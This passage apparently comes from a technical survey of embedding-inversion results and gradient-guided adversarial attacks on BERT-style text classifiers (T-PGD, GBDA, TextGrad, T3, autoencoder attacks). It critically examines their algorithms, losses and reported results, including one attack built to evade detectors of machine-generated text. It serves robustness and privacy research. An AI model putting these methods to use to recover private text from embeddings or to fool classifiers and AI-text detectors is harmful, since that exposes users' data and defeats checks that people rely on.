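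For 32-token Wikipedia passages encoded with GTR-base, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6% of the passages exactly, and keeping several guesses raised this to 92%. In a separate comparison, a corrector given the vectors of its own guesses recovered 52.0% of the texts, compared with 4.2% for one without them. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 encoder, exact recovery was 60.9% for texts of about 32 tokens and 8.0% for texts of about 81.

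In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the GTR-base test and got 94%. They also found that a decoder works best on texts of the length it was trained on. The OpenAI decoder trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts exactly.

The method still works on newer encoders, but recovery varies widely with the kind of text. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used inputs of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds, keeping only one guess per round. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and 14.8% and 11.1% from GTR-base. They suspect that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" made the health questions easier to recover.

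### All positions or one vector, early or late layers

*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs text from a single hidden state of a language model, that of the last token. A small trained adapter network converts the state into a few artificial token embeddings, and a second language model writes the text from these in one pass. Using states from layer 10 of four models, the method recovered about half the words of 16-token texts. Its mistakes tend to keep the form and change the details. For example, a list of shipwrecks in September 1842 became one for January 1840, and a singer named Rob James became Mark Jones.

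At the other extreme, *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from the states of all positions in the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table compares the tests by how many numbers the decoder receives per token it has to recover.

| Test | Source of the vectors | Tokens | Numbers per token | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
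| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, all positions | 20 | 768 | 100% exact |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, middle layer, all positions | 4,112 | 4,096 | token F1 of 0.87 |
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base, pooled output | 32 | 24 | 92% exact, token F1 of 0.99 |
| Morris and colleagues | text-embedding-ada-002, pooled output | about 81 | about 19 | 8% exact, token F1 of 0.84 |
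| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 10, last token | 16 | 256 | ROUGE-1 of 0.48 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 10, last token | 64 | 64 | ROUGE-1 of about 0.3 |

Token F1 and ROUGE-1 both measure overlap in single tokens or words, and a perfect match scores 1, but they are not interchangeable. A vector for every position clearly helps with long texts. Rep2Text has far more numbers per token than Vec2Text but recovers less, so vector size can't be the whole explanation. Rep2Text has no correction loop, which may account for much of the gap. Its vectors also come from a model trained to predict the next token rather than to represent a whole text. No test in the table changes only one of these factors.

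The effect of depth also depends on the method. Dong and colleagues adjust a full set of input embeddings until they reproduce the observed states, then pick the nearest tokens. In deep layers the gradients become too large for this to work, so they search only among combinations of a fixed set of base vectors, which leaves fewer quantities to adjust. SIPIT avoids the problem by testing real tokens. Middle layers work best when reconstructing a sentence from a single last-token state. Of the six layers Zhao and colleagues tried, from the 5th to the 30th, word recovery peaked at the 15th and recovery of sentence structure at the 10th. In early layers, the last token has presumably gathered too little information from the words before it, and later layers seem to keep the topic better than the wording.

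For an attack on a BERT classifier, these results suggest using the middle layers, where fine-tuning has changed the states little and the ready-made head decodes most tokens correctly. A decoder trained on the classifier's own states might do as well at the last layer, but its training data would have to be collected first.

### From real sentences to altered states

Apart from the edited biographies, every vector so far came from a real sentence, so there was a right answer to recover, but an altered state usually has no right answer. Good reconstruction also doesn't predict whether an attack will work, because a very accurate decoder may undo a small perturbation, while a poor one may fool the classifier through its own mistakes.

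Trained decoders can also fail on vectors that differ slightly from their training vectors. Morris and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate of the GTR-base vectors. BLEU, a measure of overlap in short word sequences, fell to 13% of its previous value, although the vectors remained almost as useful for search. Over 768 coordinates, this noise has a typical length of 0.28, which is substantial because GTR-base vectors normally have length one. Rounding has a similar effect. When Seputis and colleagues stored the vectors with 8 bits per number, BLEU on one set of texts fell from 59.1 to 19.0. Since 8-bit rounding caused no collisions in von Strauss's tests on other models, this drop is probably due more to the limits of what the decoder had learned than to missing information.

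Neither noise nor rounding can stand in for an attack, however, because an attacker chooses the direction and may need a much shorter step.

Recovery scores are also weak evidence that a reconstructed sentence keeps its original label. Zhao and colleagues had a language model rate how well their reconstructions kept the topic, and the average for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.91 out of 1. But a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same film share a topic and most of their words. Kao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on sentiment, but they counted correct tokens, not how often the classifier still gave the reconstructed review its correct label.

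## Attack experiments that decode the classifier's own hidden layers

Yuan and colleagues used BERT's masked-language-model head as the decoder in T-PGD (Textual Projected Gradient Descent), drawing on Kao and colleagues' results with that head. The attack takes its gradients from a proxy BERT classifier and needs to see only the victim model's predicted labels.

### The search loop

T-PGD first replaces one randomly chosen token of the sentence x with BERT's mask token. It looks up the embeddings e₀ of the masked sentence and draws a small random perturbation δ₀. Then it repeats these steps, with i counting up from 1:

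1. Add the current perturbation to the embeddings: eᵢ = eᵢ₋₁ + δᵢ₋₁.
2. Run eᵢ through the proxy's first m layers to get the hidden states hᵢ = f1(eᵢ).
3. Apply the masked-language-model head to hᵢ and take the highest-scoring token at each position. These tokens form a candidate sentence.
4. Measure how similar the candidate is to x. Skip to step 6 if the candidate has come up before, or if an earlier candidate was at least as similar.
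5. Send the candidate to the victim. Stop and return it if the victim gets it wrong, its similarity is above a fixed threshold and it contains no antonym of a word it replaced.
6. Otherwise, run the rest of the proxy on hᵢ, compute the gradient of the loss and update the perturbation.

If no candidate has succeeded after a set number of steps, the search starts again with a new random perturbation. The update in step 6 is

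g = ∇L(f2(hᵢ), y), taken with respect to δᵢ₋₁

δᵢ = Proj( δᵢ₋₁ + α · g/‖g‖ )

where ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in g. Unlike image PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign, T-PGD keeps the gradient's proportions, so the tokens to which the loss is most sensitive move the most.

Proj is meant to keep the perturbation within a length of ε, but in the printed algorithm ε limits each step and not the total, because step 1 adds each δ to embeddings that have already moved. After 100 steps, the embeddings could be as far as 100ε from where they began. Yuan and colleagues also describe Proj as re-initialising a perturbation that exceeds the limit, whereas ordinary PGD projects it back.

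The victim model receives each candidate as ordinary text, so the re-encoding check is part of the search. The attacker also doesn't have to guess how far beyond the decision boundary to go, because the search moves outwards and tries new sentences as the decoder produces them.

### From "good" to "great"

A single step is often too short to change any word, so the search must be able to continue from a vector that matches no word. In Yuan and colleagues' example, a review asks George to "hire good real director". T-PGD changes "good" to "great", while an attack that takes replacements from a knowledge base changes it to "full".

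Some earlier gradient attacks would compute the gradient once, at "good", and pick the word whose direction from "good" is closest to the gradient's. Suppose, with made-up coordinates, that "good" is at (0, 0), "full" at (4, 0) and "great" at (2, 3), and that the gradient at "good" points right. A one-step attack then picks "full". But the gradient changes as the vector moves. Suppose T-PGD takes three steps of length one, first right, then diagonally, then straight up, and the decoder returns the nearest word.

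| Step | Position | Distance to "good" | Distance to "full" | Distance to "great" | Decoded word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.16 | good |
| 2 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.79 | 2.53 | 2.24 | good |
| 3 | (1.6, 1.8) | 2.41 | 3.00 | 1.26 | great |

The first two steps leave the text unchanged, but their movement adds up, so the third step starts from (1.6, 0.8). If T-PGD went back to the embedding of the decoded word after each step, it would return to (0, 0), compute the same gradient and decode "good" every time.

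The real search moves all the token embeddings at once, and the head decodes them only after m layers have mixed them, so moving the embedding of "director" can change which word replaces "good". Yuan and colleagues use the sentence only to illustrate the search and don't give a classifier's predictions for it.

### The two-part loss

If the search simply made the proxy's classification loss as large as possible, it could wreck the sentence. Yuan and colleagues therefore use

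L = L1 + β · L2

L1 is the proxy's classification loss. L2 is a reconstruction loss, which grows as the masked-language-model head gives less probability to the original words.

The search always moves in the direction that increases L. The attacker wants L1 to rise and L2 to stay low, so β has to be negative. With β = −0.5, for example, a step that raises L1 by 0.4 and L2 by 1.0 lowers L by 0.1. A step that raises L1 by 0.3 and L2 by 0.2 increases L by 0.2, so the search moves in that direction instead. A positive β would push the search toward making the original words unrecoverable.

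The two parts conflict to some extent, since the sentence that the reconstruction loss favours most is the original, which the victim classifies correctly.

### The mask, the filters and the choice of layer

The random mask makes the search's starting points more varied, because the head has to fill the gap from context. It can also change a word without using the gradient. When the mask was removed, the attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, fell from 97.00% to 92.20%, while similarity hardly changed.

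T-PGD measures similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which turns each sentence into one vector. Two sentences with the same vector get the maximum score of 1. The rule, as the paper states it, is that each new candidate must score higher than all earlier ones, so the search would end if the decoder ever returned the original sentence. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the average of about 200 queries per sentence reported below, which would require a very long run of ever closer candidates. The code probably applies it more loosely. Yuan and colleagues refer readers to a notebook in their code repository, *T-PGD*, for the threshold and other hyperparameters.

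The antonym filter looks up the original words in WordNet, a dictionary database that lists opposites. It is there because "good" and "bad" have similar vectors, as Miyato and colleagues' list of neighbours showed. It can't catch a reversal of meaning that doesn't involve a listed pair of opposites, such as a dropped "not".

The layer m depends on the dataset. Yuan and colleagues tried different layers on 100 sentences, with BERT as the victim, and found that decoding from a later layer gave sentences closer to the originals but fooled the victim less often. They chose the layer with the lowest similarity that was still at least 0.8, which by the same trade-off should fool the victim most often. This gave layer 10 for SST-2, layer 11 for MNLI and layer 7 for AG News. Layers 10 and 11 are later than the middle layers that Kao and colleagues' reconstruction results would suggest.

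### Success against four classifiers

Yuan and colleagues attacked classifiers built on BERT and on three related models, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet. They used three datasets, SST-2, MNLI and AG News, and sampled 1,000 texts from each that the models classified correctly. SST-2 has two classes and sentences averaging 16.5 words. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. AG News consists of news items in four categories.

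The experiments compared T-PGD with five other attacks. Four of them replace words directly and need the victim model's confidence scores. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, TextFooler uses words with similar embeddings, PSO searches among words with related meanings, and *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) uses replacements generated by a masked language model. The fifth, GBDA, uses gradients and is described below. The table shows whichever of the five had the highest success rate in each case.

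| Dataset | Victim | T-PGD success | T-PGD similarity | Best rival | Rival's success | Rival's similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 97.00% | 0.92 | BERT-Attack | 90.36% | 0.81 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 94.75% | 0.89 | BERT-Attack | 93.53% | 0.88 |
| SST-2 | ALBERT | 93.59% | 0.90 | BERT-Attack | 92.43% | 0.79 |
| SST-2 | XLNet | 97.29% | 0.91 | BERT-Attack | 97.26% | 0.84 |
| MNLI | BERT | 93.96% | 0.92 | BERT-Attack | 87.68% | 0.87 |
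| MNLI | RoBERTa | 94.55% | 0.91 | BERT-Attack | 91.26% | 0.89 |
| MNLI | ALBERT | 94.65% | 0.93 | BERT-Attack | 89.65% | 0.89 |
| MNLI | XLNet | 93.63% | 0.90 | TextFooler | 84.70% | 0.82 |
| AG News | BERT | 94.47% | 0.75 | TextFooler | 88.71% | 0.81 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 99.30% | 0.87 | BERT-Attack | 82.58% | 0.85 |
| AG News | ALBERT | 99.24% | 0.87 | BERT-Attack | 91.28% | 0.81 |
| AG News | XLNet | 94.05% | 0.89 | BERT-Attack | 91.50% | 0.86 |

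T-PGD has the highest success rate in all twelve cases, although it gets less information from the victim than the word-replacement attacks. Some of the margins are tiny. Yuan and colleagues report single runs, and with about 1,000 sentences a success rate of 97% has a standard error of roughly half a percentage point, so T-PGD and BERT-Attack are tied against XLNet on SST-2. (A figure like 97.29% can't come from exactly 1,000 attacks, so the number of sentences must have varied somewhat.)

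T-PGD produced its lowest-quality sentences against BERT on AG News. Their similarity was only 0.75, while all four word-replacement attacks reached at least 0.79, and their perplexity increased by 625, the most of any attack. The low similarity is odd because BERT was also the victim in the tests used to choose the layer, and those tests were supposed to keep similarity at 0.8 or above.

T-PGD's generally high similarity scores should also be given less weight, because the attack uses USE to decide which candidates to try and which to accept, and Yuan and colleagues then use USE to grade the results. Selecting candidates this way tends to raise their scores.

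On MNLI, an automatic checker found almost one fewer grammar error per text after the attack for three of the four victim models. Decoding may explain part of this drop. In one printed MNLI example, the original has a space before the final full stop and the attacked version doesn't. Yuan and colleagues write that T-PGD had the fewest grammar errors and the lowest perplexity on MNLI and AG News, but in their results GBDA has lower perplexity than T-PGD for all four victims on AG News.

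The printed examples all fooled XLNet, but their changes vary a lot. One replaces "high" with "unique" in a review that compares a film to "a high school film project". Another changes "the movie bounces all over the map" to "the movie bounce & all over & map". An AG News story about iTunes selling a Band Aid single keeps its topic, but "ipod owners" becomes "dar norman". People who labelled a sample of T-PGD's SST-2 sentences agreed with the original label less often than they did for unaltered reviews.

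### How much the gradient contributes

Yuan and colleagues ran ablations in which they removed one component and repeated the attack. Two of these, both on SST-2, help separate the gradient's effect from that of the attack's other components. In one, they replaced the gradient-based perturbation with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In the other, they set β to zero, which removes the reconstruction loss. Each table cell gives the success rate and the similarity.

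| Victim | Full T-PGD | Random noise | No reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.00%, 0.92 | 47.48%, 0.79 | 100%, 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | 94.75%, 0.89 | 56.59%, 0.79 | 100%, 0.84 |
| ALBERT | 93.59%, 0.90 | 51.36%, 0.79 | 100%, 0.83 |
| XLNet | 97.29%, 0.91 | 49.94%, 0.84 | 99.42%, 0.83 |

Random noise fools the victim on about half the sentences. Nothing about the classifier guides the direction of the search in these runs, so the successes must come from the head's word choices, the mask and trying many candidates on the victim. A success rate of 97% is therefore much weaker evidence that the gradient helps than it would be if noise had achieved 5%.

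The gap of 38 to 50 percentage points between the first two columns doesn't cleanly measure the gradient's contribution either, because the noise replaces both the gradient's push towards the wrong class and its pull towards the original words in T-PGD. Comparing the second and third columns avoids this problem, because the run without a reconstruction loss follows only the push towards the wrong class. Against BERT, both runs have a similarity of 0.79, but the gradient run succeeds on every sentence and the noise run on fewer than half. The results for XLNet are nearly the same. So the gradient seems to roughly double the success rate at a given similarity.

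However, the two runs may not have searched equally far from the original. If new noise was drawn at each step, the steps partly cancelled out. A hundred random steps typically end about ten step lengths from the start, compared with a hundred step lengths for steps in a steady direction.

The reconstruction loss lowers attack success by 2 to 6 points but makes the sentences much better. Without it, the increase in perplexity for BERT went from 344 to 876, and the number of added grammar errors per sentence went from 0.62 to 1.45. When Yuan and colleagues made β more strongly negative, similarity first rose and then fell, while success kept falling. They conclude that one should not give the term too much weight. Similarity may eventually fall because a heavily restrained search needs more steps, and so drifts further, before it finds a sentence that fools the victim.

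The ablations leave out the simplest control, which is to mask and decode each sentence without perturbing it, then test the result on the victim. This would show how much of the 47% comes from the decoder's own mistakes. Yuan and colleagues also don't report how often the proxy misclassified the altered hidden states but classified the decoded sentence correctly, so their experiments don't show how often decoding undoes the error, which the theory suggests is a major obstacle. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, describe how T-PGD turns perturbed embeddings into text, but still list how such perturbations translate into text as a question for further research.

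### The cost in queries

Yuan and colleagues counted queries for the attacks against XLNet on SST-2.

| Attack | Success | Similarity | Queries per sentence | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 77.26% | 0.83 | 147 | 20.2% |
| TextFooler | 89.17% | 0.82 | 97 | 20.2% |
| PSO | 87.02% | 0.76 | 5,114 | 16.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 97.26% | 0.84 | 67 | 23.8% |
| GBDA | 56.56% | 0.64 | 103 | 45.0% |
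| T-PGD | 97.29% | 0.91 | 211 | 14.8% |

T-PGD changed the fewest words, about two or three in a typical SST-2 sentence, but it needed three times as many queries as BERT-Attack. With a limit of 500 steps, it needed about 90 queries and succeeded on 89.27% of the sentences, about as many as TextFooler.

An attack that tries many candidates can succeed often even if each candidate rarely works. If each candidate had an independent 0.32% chance of fooling the victim, at least one of 200 candidates would succeed about 47% of the time, which is the rate random noise achieved against BERT. A 97% success rate would require a chance of about 1.7% per candidate. These numbers only illustrate the scale, because candidates from one search are not independent and Yuan and colleagues give no query counts for the noise runs. But they suggest that the gradient makes each candidate several times more likely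 to work, although most candidates still fail. Consistent with this, finished sentences made against BERT fooled RoBERTa less than half the time when Yuan and colleagues tested them without a new search.

Like T-PGD, BERT-Attack gets its words from a masked language model, but it never perturbs a vector. It ranks words by how much they affect the victim model's confidence and replaces them one after another. It ties with T-PGD against XLNet using a third as many queries, which suggests that a masked language model's proposals and a good search are enough for a high success rate. T-PGD's gradient seems to replace the confidence scores and reduce the number of changed words.

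### GBDA: a distribution over tokens instead of a decoder

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), which uses gradients without decoding hidden states. GBDA searches for a probability distribution from which it can draw many adversarial sentences, rather than for a single sentence.

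For a sentence of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, the distribution has a table Θ of n × V adjustable numbers. Softmax turns each row into token probabilities for one position in the sentence. At the start, the original token's entry in each row is 12 or 15 and all others are zero. With a vocabulary of 30,000, an entry of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 84%, and 15 gives about 99%.

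Drawing a token is a jump from one word to another, so it has no useful gradient. GBDA replaces the draw with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax:

π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + gᵢᵥ)/T)

Each gᵢⱼ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. Picking the token with the largest Θᵢⱼ + gᵢⱼ would be the same as drawing from the softmax probabilities. At a low temperature T, π̃ᵢ puts nearly all its weight on that token, while at a higher one it spreads the weight over several. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, such as 90% "good" and 10% "great", so the attacker can compute a gradient back to Θ.

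GBDA lowers the average, over random draws, of

margin loss + λ₁ · (language-model loss) + λ₂ · (1 − BERTScore)

The first term, a margin loss, reaches zero once a wrong class scores higher than the correct one by a set amount. The second penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability. The third uses BERTScore, which compares the hidden states of the original and altered text token by token. After 100 rounds of optimisation, GBDA draws up to 100 sentences from the distribution and tries them on the model until one fools it.

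GBDA's averaged embeddings serve the same purpose as T-PGD's altered vectors. They generally match no real sentence, so a sampled sentence can fail to fool the model even when the average succeeds. GBDA then samples again and T-PGD takes another step, but neither method ensures that the text will fool the model whenever the vectors do.

With full access to a BERT classifier, GBDA reduced its accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%, with a USE similarity of 0.82. On IMDB, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 3.0%, with a similarity of 0.92. Guo and colleagues measured these results after converting the attack's tokens to text and tokenizing that text again, which can produce different tokens. In their example, GBDA produces "jui" and "cy", but the tokenizer splits the resulting word "juicy" into "juic" and "y". Such mismatches affected about 2% of tokens and rarely undid the attack.

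The language-model term visibly improves fluency. In a news item about Turkey's accession talks with the European Union, GBDA with this term replaced "Turkey" with "Barcelona" in one place. Without it, the text contained "accessrage negotiations". But a fluent edit can still change the correct label. In an MNLI example, the first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed certain official values "where available". GBDA changed the second sentence from "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the prediction changed from contradiction to entailment. The new prediction is arguably correct, which would make this a counterfactual rather than an adversarial example.

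GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, and T-PGD has the same restriction because its decoder returns one token per position. But GBDA has far more numbers to adjust. For 20 tokens, Θ has 600,000 entries, compared with 15,360 in T-PGD's perturbation. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this is excessive.

### Comparing the two, and later attacks

In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, GBDA looks much weaker than T-PGD, with a success rate of 57.19% against BERT on SST-2. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, got 85.70% for GBDA on the same dataset with their own BERT classifier. Access probably explains much of the difference, since Hou and colleagues gave the attack the victim's gradients, while Yuan and colleagues gave it only the victim's decisions. Results for the other rivals also vary. BERT-Attack's success rate against BERT on AG News was 81.25% in one paper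 and 62.41% in the other, where attacks could change at most a quarter of the words. T-PGD's lead over any particular rival therefore depends partly on the test conditions.

Hou and colleagues' own attack, TextGrad, gives a cleaner estimate of how much gradients help. A masked language model first proposes replacements for each position. The attack then uses PGD to adjust two sets of probabilities, one for which positions to change and one for which replacement to use, and draws sentences from them. For comparison, they ran a greedy search that chose from the same kind of list using the victim's scores but not gradients. Against BERT on SST-2, TextGrad succeeded on 93.51% of the sentences and the greedy search on 87.79%. On AG News, the figures were 74.51% and 60.35%. Gradients still help when both attacks choose from the same kind of list, but by much less than the comparison with random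 noise suggests, because the victim's scores guide the greedy search.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines the earlier approaches to attack detectors of machine-generated text. The attack uses only the detector's output and the gradients of a proxy model. It perturbs the embeddings of only the most important tokens, with a single gradient step, and decodes the result with the proxy's language-modelling head. It then takes the head's top choices at each of these positions as candidates, rather than accepting the whole decoded sentence, and keeps those with the same part of speech as the original word. Finally, it swaps in one word at a time, starting with the most important token, and queries the detector after each swap.

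Once a text fools the detector, the attack restores the original words one by one, keeping each one if the detector is still fooled. The attack succeeded on 96.58% of texts, with about a quarter of the queries that rival attacks needed. T-PGD has no such step, so its output may contain changes that are unrelated to the error. In the Band Aid story, for example, XLNet might have made the same mistake if "ipod owners" had stayed.

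## Attack experiments that decode a separately trained text autoencoder

T-PGD perturbs the vectors of a BERT classifier. An attacker can instead perturb the vectors of a separate text autoencoder with encoder E and decoder D. The attacker encodes the sentence x as z = E(x), adds a perturbation δ, and gives the classifier the decoded text x′ = D(z + δ). The classifier never processes z, so the attacker can use only its prediction for x′ or, with white-box access, a gradient backpropagated through the decoder to z.

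### Better sentences, weaker evidence about the classifier

Unlike BERT's masked-language-model head, an autoencoder's decoder usually generates one word at a time, each based on the words before it. It can therefore change a sentence's length and word order and still produce something that reads like a sentence.

A missing preimage also matters less here, because the classifier reads only finished text and so contains no error for the decoder to undo. Gradient-based attacks still have a smaller version of the problem, because they must replace the decoder's choice of words with a smooth approximation during the search.

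A successful attack on the autoencoder's latent vector z reveals less about the classifier's own representations than an attack on the classifier's hidden state h. Suppose that the autoencoder places "a warm film" close to "a cold film" because they share most of their words, while the classifier's hidden states for them are far apart. A small step in z is then a large step in h, so a changed prediction doesn't show that the decision boundary is close to the original sentence. The length of the perturbation δ measures similarity only in the autoencoder's representation. Because this distance doesn't depend on the classifier under attack, it can be used to compare classifiers, including those without hidden states.

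### Random search around a sentence's code

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2017), the attacker needs only the victim's predicted class. The autoencoder's encoder compresses a sentence into a code of 300 numbers, and its decoder writes a sentence from such a code. Many possible codes are unlike that of any real sentence, so decoding a randomly altered code could produce nonsense. To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues trained a generator, a network that turns a vector z of 100 random numbers into a code, against a critic, a network that tries to tell generated codes from real ones. A further network, the inverter, runs in the opposite direction and finds the z that belongs to a given code. The search takes place among values of z:

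1. Compute z₀, the inverter's vector for the sentence x.
2. Draw 100 random vectors at distances of up to 0.01 from z₀, decode each one and have the victim classify the sentences.
3. If every prediction is the same as for x, move out to distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on.
4. Once at least one prediction differs, return the sentence whose vector is closest to z₀.

Finding a sentence at a distance of 0.12 this way takes about 1,200 queries. A second version, which starts with a wide range and narrows it, was about four times as fast.

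Zhao and colleagues trained the networks on sentences of up to ten words from SNLI, a dataset for the same task as MNLI. The attack changes only the second sentence of each pair (the hypothesis), not the first (the premise). Zhao and colleagues give no success rate, because the search continues until the prediction changes. They report how far the search had to go on average over 1,260 test sentences, which was 0.12 for a simple classifier that averages word embeddings, 0.14 for an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) and 0.26 for a TreeLSTM, which also uses the sentence's grammatical structure. The classifiers' accuracies were 62.0%, 69.6% and 89.0%, respectively, so the search had to go farther to change the predictions of the more accurate ones.

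The search compares the new prediction with the old one, not with the correct label, so it can run on unlabelled text but also counts changes that are not errors. In one printed example, the premise is "The man walks among the large trees", the hypothesis is "The man is lost in the woods", and the correct label is neutral. The simplest classifier wrongly predicted contradiction. When the search changed "in the woods" to "at the woods", the prediction became neutral, so this supposed adversarial example corrected a mistake. Against the TreeLSTM, the search produced "The man is lost in a bed", and the prediction changed from neutral to contradiction. Contradiction is arguably correct here, because the premise has the man walking among trees, and the sentence would then be a counterfactual.

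The search would return a sentence even if the classifier were perfect. A perfect classifier changes its answer only where the correct answer changes, so the search would find the nearest sentence with a different correct answer. A longer average distance may therefore mean that the classifier is more robust, but it may also mean that more of the results are counterfactuals. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small perturbations keep a sentence in its class. Their samples show that this assumption is weak for text. The decoder wrote both "A man is playing an acoustic guitar" and "A man is playing with an elephant" near the sentence "A man playing an electric guitar on stage".

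Because the method needs only a model's outputs, they could also try it on Google Translate as it was in October 2017. Instead of checking for a change of class, they checked whether an English sentence with two verbs lost one of them in German. The translation of "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating" kept both verbs. In the translation of the altered version, "People sitting in a living room eating", the second verb became part of an invented noun, "Wohnzimmeressen" (living-room meal).

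### T3: perturbing a parse tree

*T3* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2020) uses a gradient to guide the search towards a specific wrong class. It copies a sentence from a review as its seed, alters the copy, and puts it in front of the complete, unchanged review.

The autoencoder works on a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In "I had an emergency situation", "had" is the root, "I" and "situation" depend on "had", and "an" and "emergency" depend on "situation". The encoder starts with the outermost words and combines their vectors until it reaches the root. The decoder works from the root outwards. It chooses each word using the hidden state and chosen word at the position above, and the type of grammatical link. The tree stays fixed, so the altered sentence has as many words as the seed and is supposed to have the same structure.

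T3 has two variants. The word-level variant perturbs the vectors of all the words. It turned the sentence above into "I had an appalled situation". The sentence-level variant perturbs only the root's vector, and the decoder writes the whole sentence from that vector. Each vector has 300 numbers, so for an added sentence of 19 tokens, the attacker can adjust 5,700 numbers in the word-level variant and 300 in the sentence-level one.

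Both variants look for a short perturbation that produces the target class t, by minimising

‖δ‖ + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ, −κ )

Here Zᵢ is the victim's raw score for class i on the altered sentence followed by the review, and c sets the balance between the two parts. With κ = 2, for example, the second part keeps falling until the target class's score leads every other class's by 2. After that, only shortening δ lowers the total. During the search, the decoder outputs weighted mixtures of words so that gradients can pass through it. At the end, it picks the top word at each position. This last step can undo the attack, so the lead of κ provides a margin.

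The attacks were tested on BERT and a self-attentive model (SAM), an older recurrent network. Both predicted a Yelp review's star rating from its text. The attacks tried to change the prediction to five stars for reviews with fewer than three stars, and to one star for reviews with more than three. The table includes Seq2Sick, an existing gradient attack that edits the words of the added sentence directly, without an autoencoder. The sentence-level results come from an earlier version of the paper, *AdvCodec* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2019).

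| Victim | Attack | Reached the target class | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | T3, word-level | 99.0% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| BERT | T3, sentence-level | 46.6% | 70.3% | 36.3% |
| BERT | Seq2Sick | 97.4% | 70.3% | 1.2% |
| SAM | T3, word-level | 95.6% | 70.4% | 3.3% |
| SAM | T3, sentence-level | 75.6% | 70.4% | 19.0% |
| SAM | Seq2Sick | 93.3% | 70.4% | 4.8% |

Wang and colleagues also report untargeted success rates, such as 63.7% for the sentence-level attack on BERT. These rates include the roughly 30% of reviews that the victim already got wrong. The fall in accuracy implies that the sentence-level attack succeeded on at least 48% of the reviews that BERT had classified correctly.

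The word-level variant does only slightly better than Seq2Sick, so a high success rate doesn't require an autoencoder. The sentence-level variant makes more use of the autoencoder and produces better language, but it succeeds less often. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the grammatical constraints on the decoder. The sentence-level variant also has far fewer values to adjust, which may contribute.

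Even if the attack leaves a review intact, the correct label can change because the added sentence is also part of the classifier's input. One positive review praises a café that is "quite busy and not very big". The attack added a garbled copy in front that called the place "quite busy and thieves very big", and the prediction became negative. In *AdvCodec*, Wang and colleagues note that the added text tends to have the opposite sentiment to the review. Some of the changed predictions may therefore be reasonable responses to mixed evidence. The experiments also lack a control that tests the victim classifier on the review with an unperturbed reconstruction of the seed in front.

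The attack's success depends heavily on the autoencoder. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues attacked BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage, by adding a misleading sentence to the passage. BiDAF's F1 score against the correct answers fell from 70.6 to 17.6 with word-level T3 and to 34.0 with sentence-level T3, but only to 57.5 when they replaced the tree autoencoder with an ordinary LSTM one. The LSTM autoencoder also reconstructed text less well, with an average loss of 1.43 compared with 0.63 for the tree autoencoder. The comparison isn't quite even, because the tree decoder receives the sentence's grammatical structure along with the vectors.

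### Training a generator to write adversarial text

Both of these attacks start a new search for every sentence. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020) instead trained the autoencoder itself to fool a particular victim model, a small convolutional network called TextCNN. Once trained, the autoencoder generates adversarial film reviews without using TextCNN again.

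The autoencoder is a variational one, which means that its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in z and then draws z at random from that range. The decoder receives z together with a vector for the desired class, positive or negative. The training loss has three parts:

L = L_VAE + φ · L_adv + L_disc

L_VAE trains the model to reconstruct text accurately and keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal, so that randomly drawn values decode to sensible text. L_adv is low when the victim assigns the text to the wrong class, and φ sets the weight of this term. L_disc comes from discriminators, one per class, trained to distinguish generated reviews from real reviews of that class, and the decoder must fool them as well as the victim.

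The trained model can encode an existing review and decode it as an adversarial one, or it can generate a new review from a random z and a chosen class. Generating a new review involves no original sentence and no perturbation, since training has built the attack into the decoder's weights. Only the label has to be preserved here, so the attack succeeds if the text belongs to the chosen class and the victim classifier puts it in the other one.

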